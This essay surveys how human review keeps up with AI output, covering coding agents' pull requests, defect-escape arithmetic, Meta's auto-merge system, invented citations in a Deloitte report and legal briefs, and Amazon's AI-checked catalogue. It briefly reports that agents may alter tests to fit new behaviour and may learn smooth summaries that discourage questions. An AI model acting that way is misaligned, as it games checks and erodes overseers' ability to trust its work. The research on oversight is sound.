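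Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up with code writing by luck. Experienced programmers could read a change faster than their junior colleagues could write it, so nobody had to plan for enough reviewing time. Agents now write changes faster than experienced programmers can read them, and reviewers have no more time than before. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor to OpenAI's Codex program produces work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. An AI judge made these estimates, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved.

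### Longer queues and unread changes

Developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests* reports that GitHub's chief technology officer put the figure at 90 million in 2026 and named agents as the cause. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, counted about 93,700 pull requests per weekday from Anthropic's Claude Code between May and October 2026, and estimated 28,600 from Codex.

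Changes are also getting larger. At Meta, lines of code per human-merged change rose by 106% in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. If the two increases cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

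The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). At firms that used coding agents, review took 49% longer, and the rate at which reviewers formally requested changes nearly doubled from 13% (Cross, 2026, *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*). The extra requests suggest that reviewers were still reading the code and finding more to object to.

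Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* gives larger figures. Faros, which sells software that measures engineering work, used data on 22,000 developers to compare each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. From the lowest to the highest, the median time in review rose by 442%, merges without any review by 31%, and incidents per merged change by 243%. The 31% is a relative increase, so a team that used to merge 10% of its changes without review would now merge about 13% that way. The 243% is hard to reconcile with the report's 58% rise in monthly incidents and 16% rise in merges per developer, which would imply about 36% more incidents per merged change for a team of constant size. Faros may have drawn these figures from different groups of teams. Much else may also have changed at these companies as AI use grew.

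Review times of this kind include the days a pull request spends waiting, so a review time of one week can include only two minutes of reading.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects in 2025. They found no recorded review for 61%, and no sign that a person had helped review 84%. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because a developer may read an agent's work before submitting it, which leaves no record. People's changes also received little human review. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, people helped review 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. However, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on people's changes.

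Teams increasingly leave code review to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of these, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisation relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones.

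### Three times the changes, eleven times the escapes

The search law shows what happens when the volume of code grows and reviewing time does not. Votazz (2026) cites a survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that described teams with six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. If each reviewer has 100 minutes a day, the team has 600 minutes. The figure of 100 minutes is realistic. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that the median developer among 2,590 at one large company reported six to ten hours of reviewing a week.

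Let N be the number of changes a day and T the total reviewing time in minutes. If every change gets an equal share of the time, then

escaped defects per day = qN · exp(−T/(kN)).

With 5% of changes defective and a mean time of k = 10 minutes to find a defect, the formula gives these results:

| Changes a day | Minutes for each | Defects present | Share found | Defects escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
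| 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 86% | 0.2 |
| 60 | 10 | 3.0 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 90 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 49% | 2.3 |

Volume triples between the first row and the last, and escaped defects rise about elevenfold, which would take a team from one a week to more than two per working day. N appears twice in the formula because extra changes bring extra defects and also leave less time to review every other change.

Hiring enough reviewers to keep escapes at 0.2 a day would be expensive. With 90 changes a day, reviewers would have to spend 31 minutes on each, which would take about 28 people instead of six. Few would welcome the work, since developers ideally want to spend only about 7% of their time on review (Houck, 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*). Limiting the number of changes submitted is cheaper. In the example, cutting them from 90 a day to 60 would halve the escapes. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph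 update* (2026) describes a new setting that lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from some users.

The example is too optimistic because larger changes take longer to search, so k would probably rise with volume. But it is too pessimistic in leaving out the automatic tests that most teams run before anyone reads the code, and the extra time that good reviewers give to changes that worry them.

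### Errors that pass the automatic checks

Code reviewers have an advantage over doctors who read a draft, because they can run the program and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use this advantage. In the experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

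People readily identified visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a reviewer's confidence is of little use for deciding which changes need a second look.

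One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. The researchers traced how far each person got towards such a test.

| Furthest point reached | Silent defects |
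|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the code did meet | 5 |
| Produced a revealing result but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few of these people were so complacent that they didn't check the code, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the task required. But in 29 of the 43 failures they never tested a particular requirement, and some asked the agent to check its own code instead. In nine other failures they had evidence of the defect and still submitted faulty code.

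People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference does not show that people would have found the other defects with five more minutes. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which also suggests that time only partly explains the missed defects.

Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though only seven programmers were advanced and six were beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, everyone saw which of their solutions had failed, and the success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their tests exposed the defect and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the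 improvement. But people who checked emissions figures learned nothing from early errors that nobody pointed out, so telling reviewers what they missed may help more than just exposing them to errors.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the pattern may not hold in a larger study.

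The tasks were short, nothing depended on the result, and two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty. Reviewers at work have more at stake and often know the program better, but a much larger share of the code they see is correct, so they have less reason to check what the tests don't cover.

### Amazon's outages and a second signature

In early March 2026, some Amazon customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Financial Times reported that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (each affected a large part of the system) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president,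 reportedly wrote that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had no such sign-off rule. The company knows the causes best but has an interest in playing down AI's part. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an engineer can cause an outage by following an AI's advice without using any code it wrote. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the safety of AI-written code. But the reported rule is an obvious response to such incidents, and other companies may well try it.

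Under the search law, a second reviewer helps only by adding review time. If the team with 90 changes a day required two signatures but kept total review time at 600 minutes, it would still find only 49% of defects. If senior engineers' reviews were additional, and two thirds of the changes needed their signature, ten minutes per change would take another 600 minutes a day from the most experienced staff. Faros argues that review already burdens these engineers the most.

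A senior engineer may also know what to test. In the silent-defect experiment, intermediate programmers failed to fix 61% of the defects and advanced ones 43%. If their failures were independent, about 26% of defects would get past both an intermediate and an advanced programmer, though shared errors would probably raise that figure. The senior engineer's signature also makes someone answerable for the change, but making pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their errors. A second signature is therefore most useful on the few changes where the senior engineer knows something the first reviewer does not and has time to apply it.

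### Letting low-risk changes through unread

Newman and colleagues describe wide disagreement about human review. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation, require a person to review every pull request.

Most proposals fall in between. *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* (Bakker, 2026) would require developers to check their own changes with an agent's help, so that colleagues don't have to read every one. Osmani would match the amount of review to the harm a mistake could do. A change to a payment system would need tests, two different AI reviewers and a person who knows the system, while a minor settings change would need an automatic check and a glance.

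The search law supports this if the team can tell which changes are risky. Suppose that 30 of the 90 daily changes each have a 13% chance of a defect and the other 60 each have a 1% chance, for an average of 5%. If reviewers spend all 600 minutes on the risky 30 and leave the rest unread, about 1.1 defects escape a day, half as many as with equal attention. This is the best way to divide the time, because a risky change still has a 1.8% chance of containing a defect after 20 minutes of reading, more than an unread safe one. But if the sorting is worthless and both groups are equally risky, 3.2 defects escape a day, more than if every change got the same few minutes.

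Meta has built a system called RADAR on this principle. Software first identifies whether a person or an automated tool wrote a change. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes by people qualify, compared with the safest 20% of changes by agents, or 50% for kinds of task with a good record. Next, a language model must classify every part of the change as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change also passes the automated tests, RADAR can merge it without human review.

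The rules for agents tighten or relax according to results, as continuous assurance requires. A kind of task qualifies only after 60 days with no incidents and few reversals or human rejections, and engineers can suspend it if something goes wrong. By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged 331,000. Developers reversed its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

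That comparison is weak evidence of whether AI reviews code as well as people do, because RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of those that cause incidents. These changes would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviewed them. Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random sample of the low-risk changes to people. The existing results show that a very large company can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way with few incidents.

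AI review has not clearly reduced the workload of human reviewers. In Newman's survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up than other developers. This does not prove that the tools fail to help, because the teams with the worst review queues may be the most likely to try them. Osmani warns that AI reviewers can also share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code.

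Faros opposes tighter review for a different reason. It argues for getting better code from agents in the first place, by giving them clearer instructions and tests to pass before a person sees the result. The code would have to improve a lot to make tighter review unnecessary. With 90 changes a day and the same 600 minutes of review, the share of defective changes would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4% to bring escaped defects back to 0.2 a day.

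### Catching defects after release

A team can also limit the damage from defects it misses. In a gradual release, a small share of users gets the change first, and the team extends it to everyone only if error rates and other measurements stay normal. If they don't, software can automatically restore the previous version (a rollback).

Suppose a defect released to all users does an hour of harm before someone fixes it. If the team first releases each change to 1% of users for an hour, and monitoring catches 80% of defects in that time, the expected harm per escaped defect falls by 79%. At 90 changes a day, defects would still do the equivalent of about half an hour of harm to all users each day, compared with 12 minutes at 30 changes a day without gradual release. Monitoring would have to catch about 92% of defects to bring the harm at 90 changes a day down to 12 minutes.

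How much monitoring catches after release depends on the kind of defect. A checkout page that stops working causes a fall in orders within minutes, but a billing program that ignores refunds keeps running normally, and the first sign may be a customer's complaint weeks later. A rollback can't recover private data that has already leaked. Tests can also miss silent defects, and those in the experiment had passed all their tests. Osmani advises people to read an agent's changes to the tests more carefully than its changes to the code, because an agent may alter a test to fit the program's new behaviour.

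Later corrections to the code are another measure of what review missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises research by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code after merging it, but that more of those modifications were corrections. A team that counts these corrections can tighten its review of the kinds of change that lead to them.

### Designing agents for the people who oversee them

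*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers of agents have neglected what a person needs to supervise one. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can follow, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. People tire of these requests and approve them without reading. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use also erodes the skills people need to notice a mistake.

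Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries that discourage questions. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

Their remedies are for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. An agent could ask for the user's judgement before giving its recommendation, or ask what assumption an approval depends on. It could present a coherent piece of work once it is finished, instead of interrupting at every step. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them do some work without AI, and stop rewarding the sheer amount of output. They could also make sure that nobody approves work they benefit from, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

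Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent acts, while a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. They say better explanations would not be enough, because tired users seldom read them closely and may trust the agent more because of them. They also reject the idea that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, since no one has yet shown that such models are possible. They acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort and that employers could misuse records of how carefully people work.

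The paper is a position statement and does not test the remedies together. Earlier experiments give mixed support for the individual measures. A reminder to verify made no difference in the flight simulator, and making their own judgment first did not protect physicians from a failing AI. However, similar measures reduced overreliance in another experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with the advocates of automatic release that machines should check whatever needs no judgement, and that there should be limits on what an agent may do without permission. They disagree mainly about how much a team can safely leave until after release. It is reasonable to divide the cases by reversibility. A team can try a new page layout on 1% of users and withdraw it, but someone has to understand a command that deletes customer records before it runs. Some of that thinking can happen before the agent starts.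 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers revise an agent's plan with it and steer it away from foreseeable problems.

Extra review steps also take up reviewers' time. In the team with 90 changes a day, spending one minute answering a question about each change would leave 5.7 minutes for reading. The question would help reviewers find more defects only if it cut the mean time to find one from 10 minutes to less than 8.5. Asking which requirement the tests have not covered might do that, because most people who missed a silent defect had never tested a specific requirement. A general reminder to be careful probably would not save enough time.

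## Invented references that passed every sign-off

Invented references have got past consultants, lawyers and scientific reviewers, often after several people had approved the document. They should be easier to catch than a defect in code that passes its tests, or a question missing from a reply to a patient, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists.

### A government report that cited books nobody had written

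In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the rules and software it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The department published the A$440,000 report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist asked about four of the works the report cited, in an enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. One of them appeared on five pages of the report. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. The fourth work was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under a false title. The report used it to support modular software design, but according to the journalist it argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) reported that the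 report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the press. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen invented items attributed to colleagues. A reader unfamiliar with those colleagues' work would have had much less reason to be suspicious.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Just before delivering the report, staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations according to a style guide. They had given the tools the full list of sources and the draft citations. All of them had received training that covered the importance of checking AI output against the source material. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors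 but missed others. Deloitte did not tell the Department of Finance who had done the review or whether they had opened any of the sources.

Some of the false entries may be real ones that the tools garbled during formatting. The Carney citation had the right author, journal, year and issue, and Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. If the tools did garble them, someone who checked every source before the formatting would have approved a different list from the one in the final report. References need checking after the last change to them, even if it seems cosmetic.

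In *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, Rudge says that the corrected version replaced an invented reference with five or more others. This fits less well with the idea that the false entries were garbled versions of real ones, because restoring a garbled entry would take only one reference. Deloitte's reviewers may have added the rest as extra support, so this does not settle how the false entries arose.

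Deloitte and its client department also disagreed about what Deloitte had admitted. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. A deputy secretary of the client department replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI. The client department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing software code. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The deputy secretary asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about a fifth of the fee, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

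Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a second review, which corrected the references and the summary of the court case. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The government publicly agreed, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, though the deputy secretary had earlier warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the report's substance.

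### Five lawyers and no check

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 a year earlier (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer (quoted in Willison), so no professional checked those filings. A patent case in Kansas shows how a professional check can fail, because the judge made each lawyer explain under penalty of perjury what they had done.

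Lexos Media, which holds patents on changing the appearance of a cursor on a website, had sued the retailer Overstock. In July 2025, Lexos's lawyers filed two briefs containing false quotations and citations. The US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026) describes what each of the five signatories did. Merken reported in *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case* that the fines totaled $12,000.

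| Signatory | Part in the two briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Wrote most of the disputed text and added ChatGPT's citations unchecked | $5,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Drafted other passages and made small edits to the co-counsel's text | None |
| Local counsel | Read both briefs on the day they were due and filed them | $1,000 |
| Senior lawyer | Did not read them and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 |
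| Lead lawyer | Did not read them | $3,000 |

The co-counsel, who had two dying relatives in hospital, had meant to check the citations but did not. In Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), this lawyer could not say whether they had been distracted or had wrongly believed the check was already done. The other four lawyers did not know that anyone had used AI. The judge ruled that all five had broken the rule, because a lawyer who signs a brief cannot delegate the duty to inquire into its legal basis. The junior lawyer was not fined because senior colleagues had not asked for a substantive review.

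Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table attached to their reply. Their opponents admitted the problem eight days later, but the judge noticed it only months afterwards, when she considered the briefs.

### References in accepted conference papers

Scientific papers depend on reviewers to check their sources, since they have no opposing side to do it. Each paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, normally has three to five reviewers. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used software to check the references in accepted papers from four conferences. They counted a reference as invented only if the work did not exist or its list of authors was substantially wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at the computer-security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references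 that were probably invented. Usually fewer than 1% of all references were invented, but a conference publishes thousands of papers with long bibliographies.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, got a much lower figure. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 invented references GPTZero found in 53 of 4,841 NeurIPS papers from the same year, about 1% of papers. The company counted every paper with at least one invented reference, so its figure should have been the higher one. But its staff confirmed every case by hand, whereas Russinovich and colleagues used software to find likely cases and also counted references with wrong author lists. The true share of papers with invented references is therefore uncertain, but such references clearly got through review.

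Invented references are also increasing rapidly in other fields. Tay summarises a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

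### Why more signatures did not help

Five independent checkers who each caught half the errors would together miss about 3%. In the Kansas case, five lawyers signed without checking the citations, so every error in the disputed passages got through. The four who had not written those passages each thought checking the sources was someone else's job. The lead lawyer's firm also said it had expected no trouble because it banned AI, but the ban did not cover the co-counsel from another firm.

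A well-formed citation was also better evidence before language models, because a writer who gave the correct volume, page and year had usually at least looked the work up, and inventing such details took some effort. Readers came to depend on this. *GhostCite* (2026) describes citations as a "trust mechanism", since readers assume that the cited work exists and supports the claim, and rarely check. Fortune (2026) notes that references are also supposed to show that authors have read the work they cite. A language model can produce an equally well-formed citation without anyone having read the work.

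In an earlier brief in the same case, the local counsel in Kansas had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original decision and corrected the entry. In the false briefs, "none of the quotes or citations" attracted attention, so the lawyer did not check them. Deloitte's staff asked AI to make every citation conform to a style guide, which would have removed the kind of irregularity that had prompted the Kansas lawyer to check.

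For the most part, we can only infer how attentive the reviewers were. The sworn statements establish that two of the Kansas lawyers never opened the briefs and that the local counsel read both in full. The statements do not show automation complacency in the usual sense, because the co-counsel was using ChatGPT for legal research for the first time and the others thought they were relying on a colleague. But all five accepted false AI output, which is still overreliance. The public letters establish only that Deloitte's reviewers caught some errors and missed others. The reviewers may have skimmed the reference list, or checked it against the style guide but never against a library catalogue.

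The best evidence on conference reviewers is a survey of 97 researchers. *GhostCite* reports that 76.7% of the reviewers among them did not thoroughly check references. This suggests that most of these reviewers had not tried to find invented references, though the survey cannot show what the reviewers of any particular paper did.

### Whether a source exists, supports the claim and matters

Checking a reference means asking whether the source exists, whether it says what the writer claims, and whether the argument needs it. Software is best at checking whether the source exists. Russinovich's *RefChecker*, the program behind the conference study, looks up each reference in five bibliographic databases, then has a language model search the web for those that are likely invented. One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted at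 NeurIPS in 2025 would cost a little over $200, excluding the cost of human review.

That examination matters because false alarms easily outnumber the invented references a tool catches. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports 97.2% accuracy for CiteAudit, another such tool. Suppose it is equally accurate on real and invented references, and 50 references in 10,000 are invented. It would flag 49 of those 50, along with 279 real ones. A person would have to look up 328 references instead of 10,000, but only 15% of the flags would be right. The Decoder also reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, flagged nearly half the genuine references. At that rate, there would be almost 5,000 false alarms in the same 10,000 references.

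Audits have run into the same problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented after a deliberately cautious manual check. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were untraceable, because the software had misread PDFs. A journal that automatically rejected papers on such evidence would punish many honest authors.

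Even a perfect check that every cited case exists would have missed most of the errors in the Kansas briefs. Of the eleven problems the judge listed, only one was a nonexistent case, and another was a citation that led to the wrong place. Most of the others were false quotations attributed to real cases. Software can often detect these by comparing the quotation with the original text. The local counsel now either checks each citation personally or uses a tool from the legal database Westlaw that makes this comparison.

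At least two of the problems involved real cases that did not support the argument, with no false quotation to reveal the mismatch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes a database search, and that a quick skim may confirm it is about a related area of law. Somebody has to read the decision to check whether it supports the claim. AI can help find the relevant passage, but its answer needs checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Current tools may do better, but somebody would still need to read the decision even if a tool found no problems.

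One way to judge whether an argument needs a source is to remove the source. When the Kansas judge struck the false material, only three case citations remained in the main brief, and none was specific to the dispute. That argument had depended heavily on invented support. Deloitte said that correcting its references changed none of its findings. Perhaps the new sources supported the findings equally well, or perhaps the findings rested on the analysis of the software and the references were largely unnecessary. In the second case, leaving some of them out would have been safer than having AI complete them.

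Spinellis suggests in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* that journals and conferences ask for less discussion of related work and accept an archived AI-assisted literature search instead. Reviewers would then have fewer decorative references to check. The risk is that nobody would read the search results, so claims of novelty could still go unexamined.

### New rules for lawyers, publishers and firms

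Florida has changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The Kansas judge wanted more than a promise or a ban on AI, so she ordered both the co-counsel and the lead lawyer to file descriptions of how their firms would ensure accurate citations. Despite the five signatures, no particular person had been assigned to check the citations. The local counsel's firm now requires the author of any AI-assisted document to verify it, and is writing a rule that local counsel must check the citations independently.

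Courts do not treat all signatories alike. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers were at fault. The judge fined two of them $3,000 but spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Such leniency may be fair to the individual, but it weakens the incentive to refuse a brief that arrives too late to check.

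Some judges also want opposing parties to help catch false citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes one court that expects all parties to report them, and another that declined to award sanctions to opposing lawyers who had not noticed them before the court did. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check, since they gain from finding an error. But checking costs their clients money, and where neither side has a lawyer, the work falls to the court.

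The AI conference ICLR has hired GPTZero to check submissions for invented references during peer review, according to Fortune. Checking at that stage lets authors answer a false alarm before the paper is published. Since 2026, the preprint site arXiv has instead limited each person to two submissions a month, as Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow*.

### Errors that nobody reported

Charlotin's count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models were largely responsible, and that hallucinations were not a major problem overall. This is plausible but cannot be established from the database, which includes only cases where a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The total number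 of false citations in court filings is unknown. The latest figures may also rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions.

As Naito points out, institutions see only the errors that their reviewers detect. The fall from 462 to 376 could mean that there were about a fifth fewer errors, or that courts noticed about a fifth fewer. Detection may have become harder. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to spot than invented cases. Some errors may also do no harm. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits.

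The conference study avoids part of this problem because Russinovich and colleagues scanned the papers without waiting for anyone to complain. However, their count leaves out real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. A court could estimate how common both kinds of error are by having someone read the cited cases in a random sample of filings, including filings that neither side had challenged.

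## Amazon's product catalogue and the use of AI to check AI

People can't check all of Amazon's product catalogue the way a lawyer can check every citation in a brief. It holds hundreds of millions of products, and sellers add or edit millions of listings a day, according to Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings*. At one minute each, checking two million listings would take more than 4,000 people a full eight-hour day. A minute would be far too short, because a listing can have dozens or even hundreds of attributes, such as colour, material or capacity. Amazon therefore has AI models write much of the product information and other AI models check it.

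### From a model's draft to a published listing

Thomke, Eisenhauer and Sahni described Amazon's AI system for writing product listings in the Harvard Business Review in 2025. *Catalog AI*, a teaching notebook based on their article, reports that most of the titles, descriptions and features the models wrote were unreliable at first, and that only a small fraction improved sales. Amazon responded with a series of checks.

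Amazon's experts evaluate drafts at the start, according to Amazon's *Going beyond AI assistants*. A cheaper test is to run the model on products whose correct values are already known, but the result depends on how the answers are scored. If the record has "navy blue" and the model answers "navy", a program that requires an exact match counts this as an error. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) tested two models with four ways of instructing them and found that the scoring method mattered more than the choice of model or instructions.

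*Using Large Language Models to Improve Product Information in E-commerce Catalogs* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that limits what a model may enter by giving it rules for the type, length and permitted values of each attribute. As a looser limit, Amazon also counts how often sellers use each value for a type of product, and treats common values as probably correct. For wireless headphones, the counts favour "Bluetooth" over "BT 5.1". They would also favour "stainless steel" over the more precise "440 stainless steel", so engineers tell the model to preserve such detail. If most sellers have copied the same mistake, this method treats the mistake as probably correct.

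A second model checks the first model's values. This matters because language models can misread ordinary retail terms. Amazon gives the example of a knife block, whose "capacity" a model might take to mean its dimensions instead of its number of slots. Writing checking instructions by hand for every attribute of every kind of product would be a huge job. *Auto prompting without training labels* (2025) describes a chain of models that writes and refines tens of thousands of these instructions without any examples labelled by people.

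Sellers can also approve or edit the drafts for their new listings. More than 900,000 have used the tool, and they accept nearly 80% of drafts with minimal edits. Amazon reported almost the same rate when only 100,000 sellers had used its listing tools. Sellers know their products, but the acceptance rate does not measure accuracy, because they may accept a value without checking it, like the doctors who left faulty drafts unedited.

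### Experiments on customers

Text that passes all these checks may still not help anyone choose a product. Amazon therefore runs controlled experiments that show some customers the new text and others the old, compares how they behave, and uses the results to guide later drafts.

Such experiments need a lot of customers. Suppose 5% of visitors to a page buy the product, and the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.25%. A standard approximation for the number of visitors who must see each version is

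n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share who buy and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.0025, each version needs about 122,000 visitors. Few products attract that many, so the retailer has to pool results from many products. A pooled experiment can show that a style of description sells better, but it can't show that a particular table is really made of oak.

Lucky results also accumulate when a company tests many drafts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new texts really raise sales and the other 950 make no difference. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, about 40 of the 50 will succeed. At the usual two-sided 5% threshold, about 24 of the other 950 will seem to raise sales by chance. More than a third of the apparent successes would then be false, and later drafts would be based on them.

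Sales are a poor measure of whether a product description is accurate. A description that wrongly calls a pan non-stick may sell more pans, and the retailer will learn of the error only from returns and complaints.

### More correct values and more wrong ones

Luo and colleagues give figures for an unnamed catalogue before and after AI filled in the gaps. They had human experts judge the values for 234 randomly chosen products. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the others, if accuracy means the share of filled fields that are correct.

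| | Fields filled | Accuracy | Correct values per 100 fields | Wrong values per 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original catalogue | 16.8% | 77.3% | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Model asked for improved values | 68.1% | 78.2% | 53.3 | 14.8 |
| Model made to complete a structured form | 94.8% | 76.2% | 72.2 | 22.6 |

Luo and colleagues report "no major drop in information accuracy", which is fair for the rate, but the number of wrong values rose about sixfold because the model filled in so many more fields. Switching from the simpler method to the form added about 19 correct values and 8 wrong ones per 100 fields, so only about 71% of the extra values were correct.

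Whether the fuller catalogue is better depends on the attribute. A missing colour may keep a product out of a customer's search, while a wrong voltage could ruin an appliance. The test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much better models have since replaced. It also measured the values before any seller or second model had checked them, and Amazon has not published a comparable figure for the values customers see.

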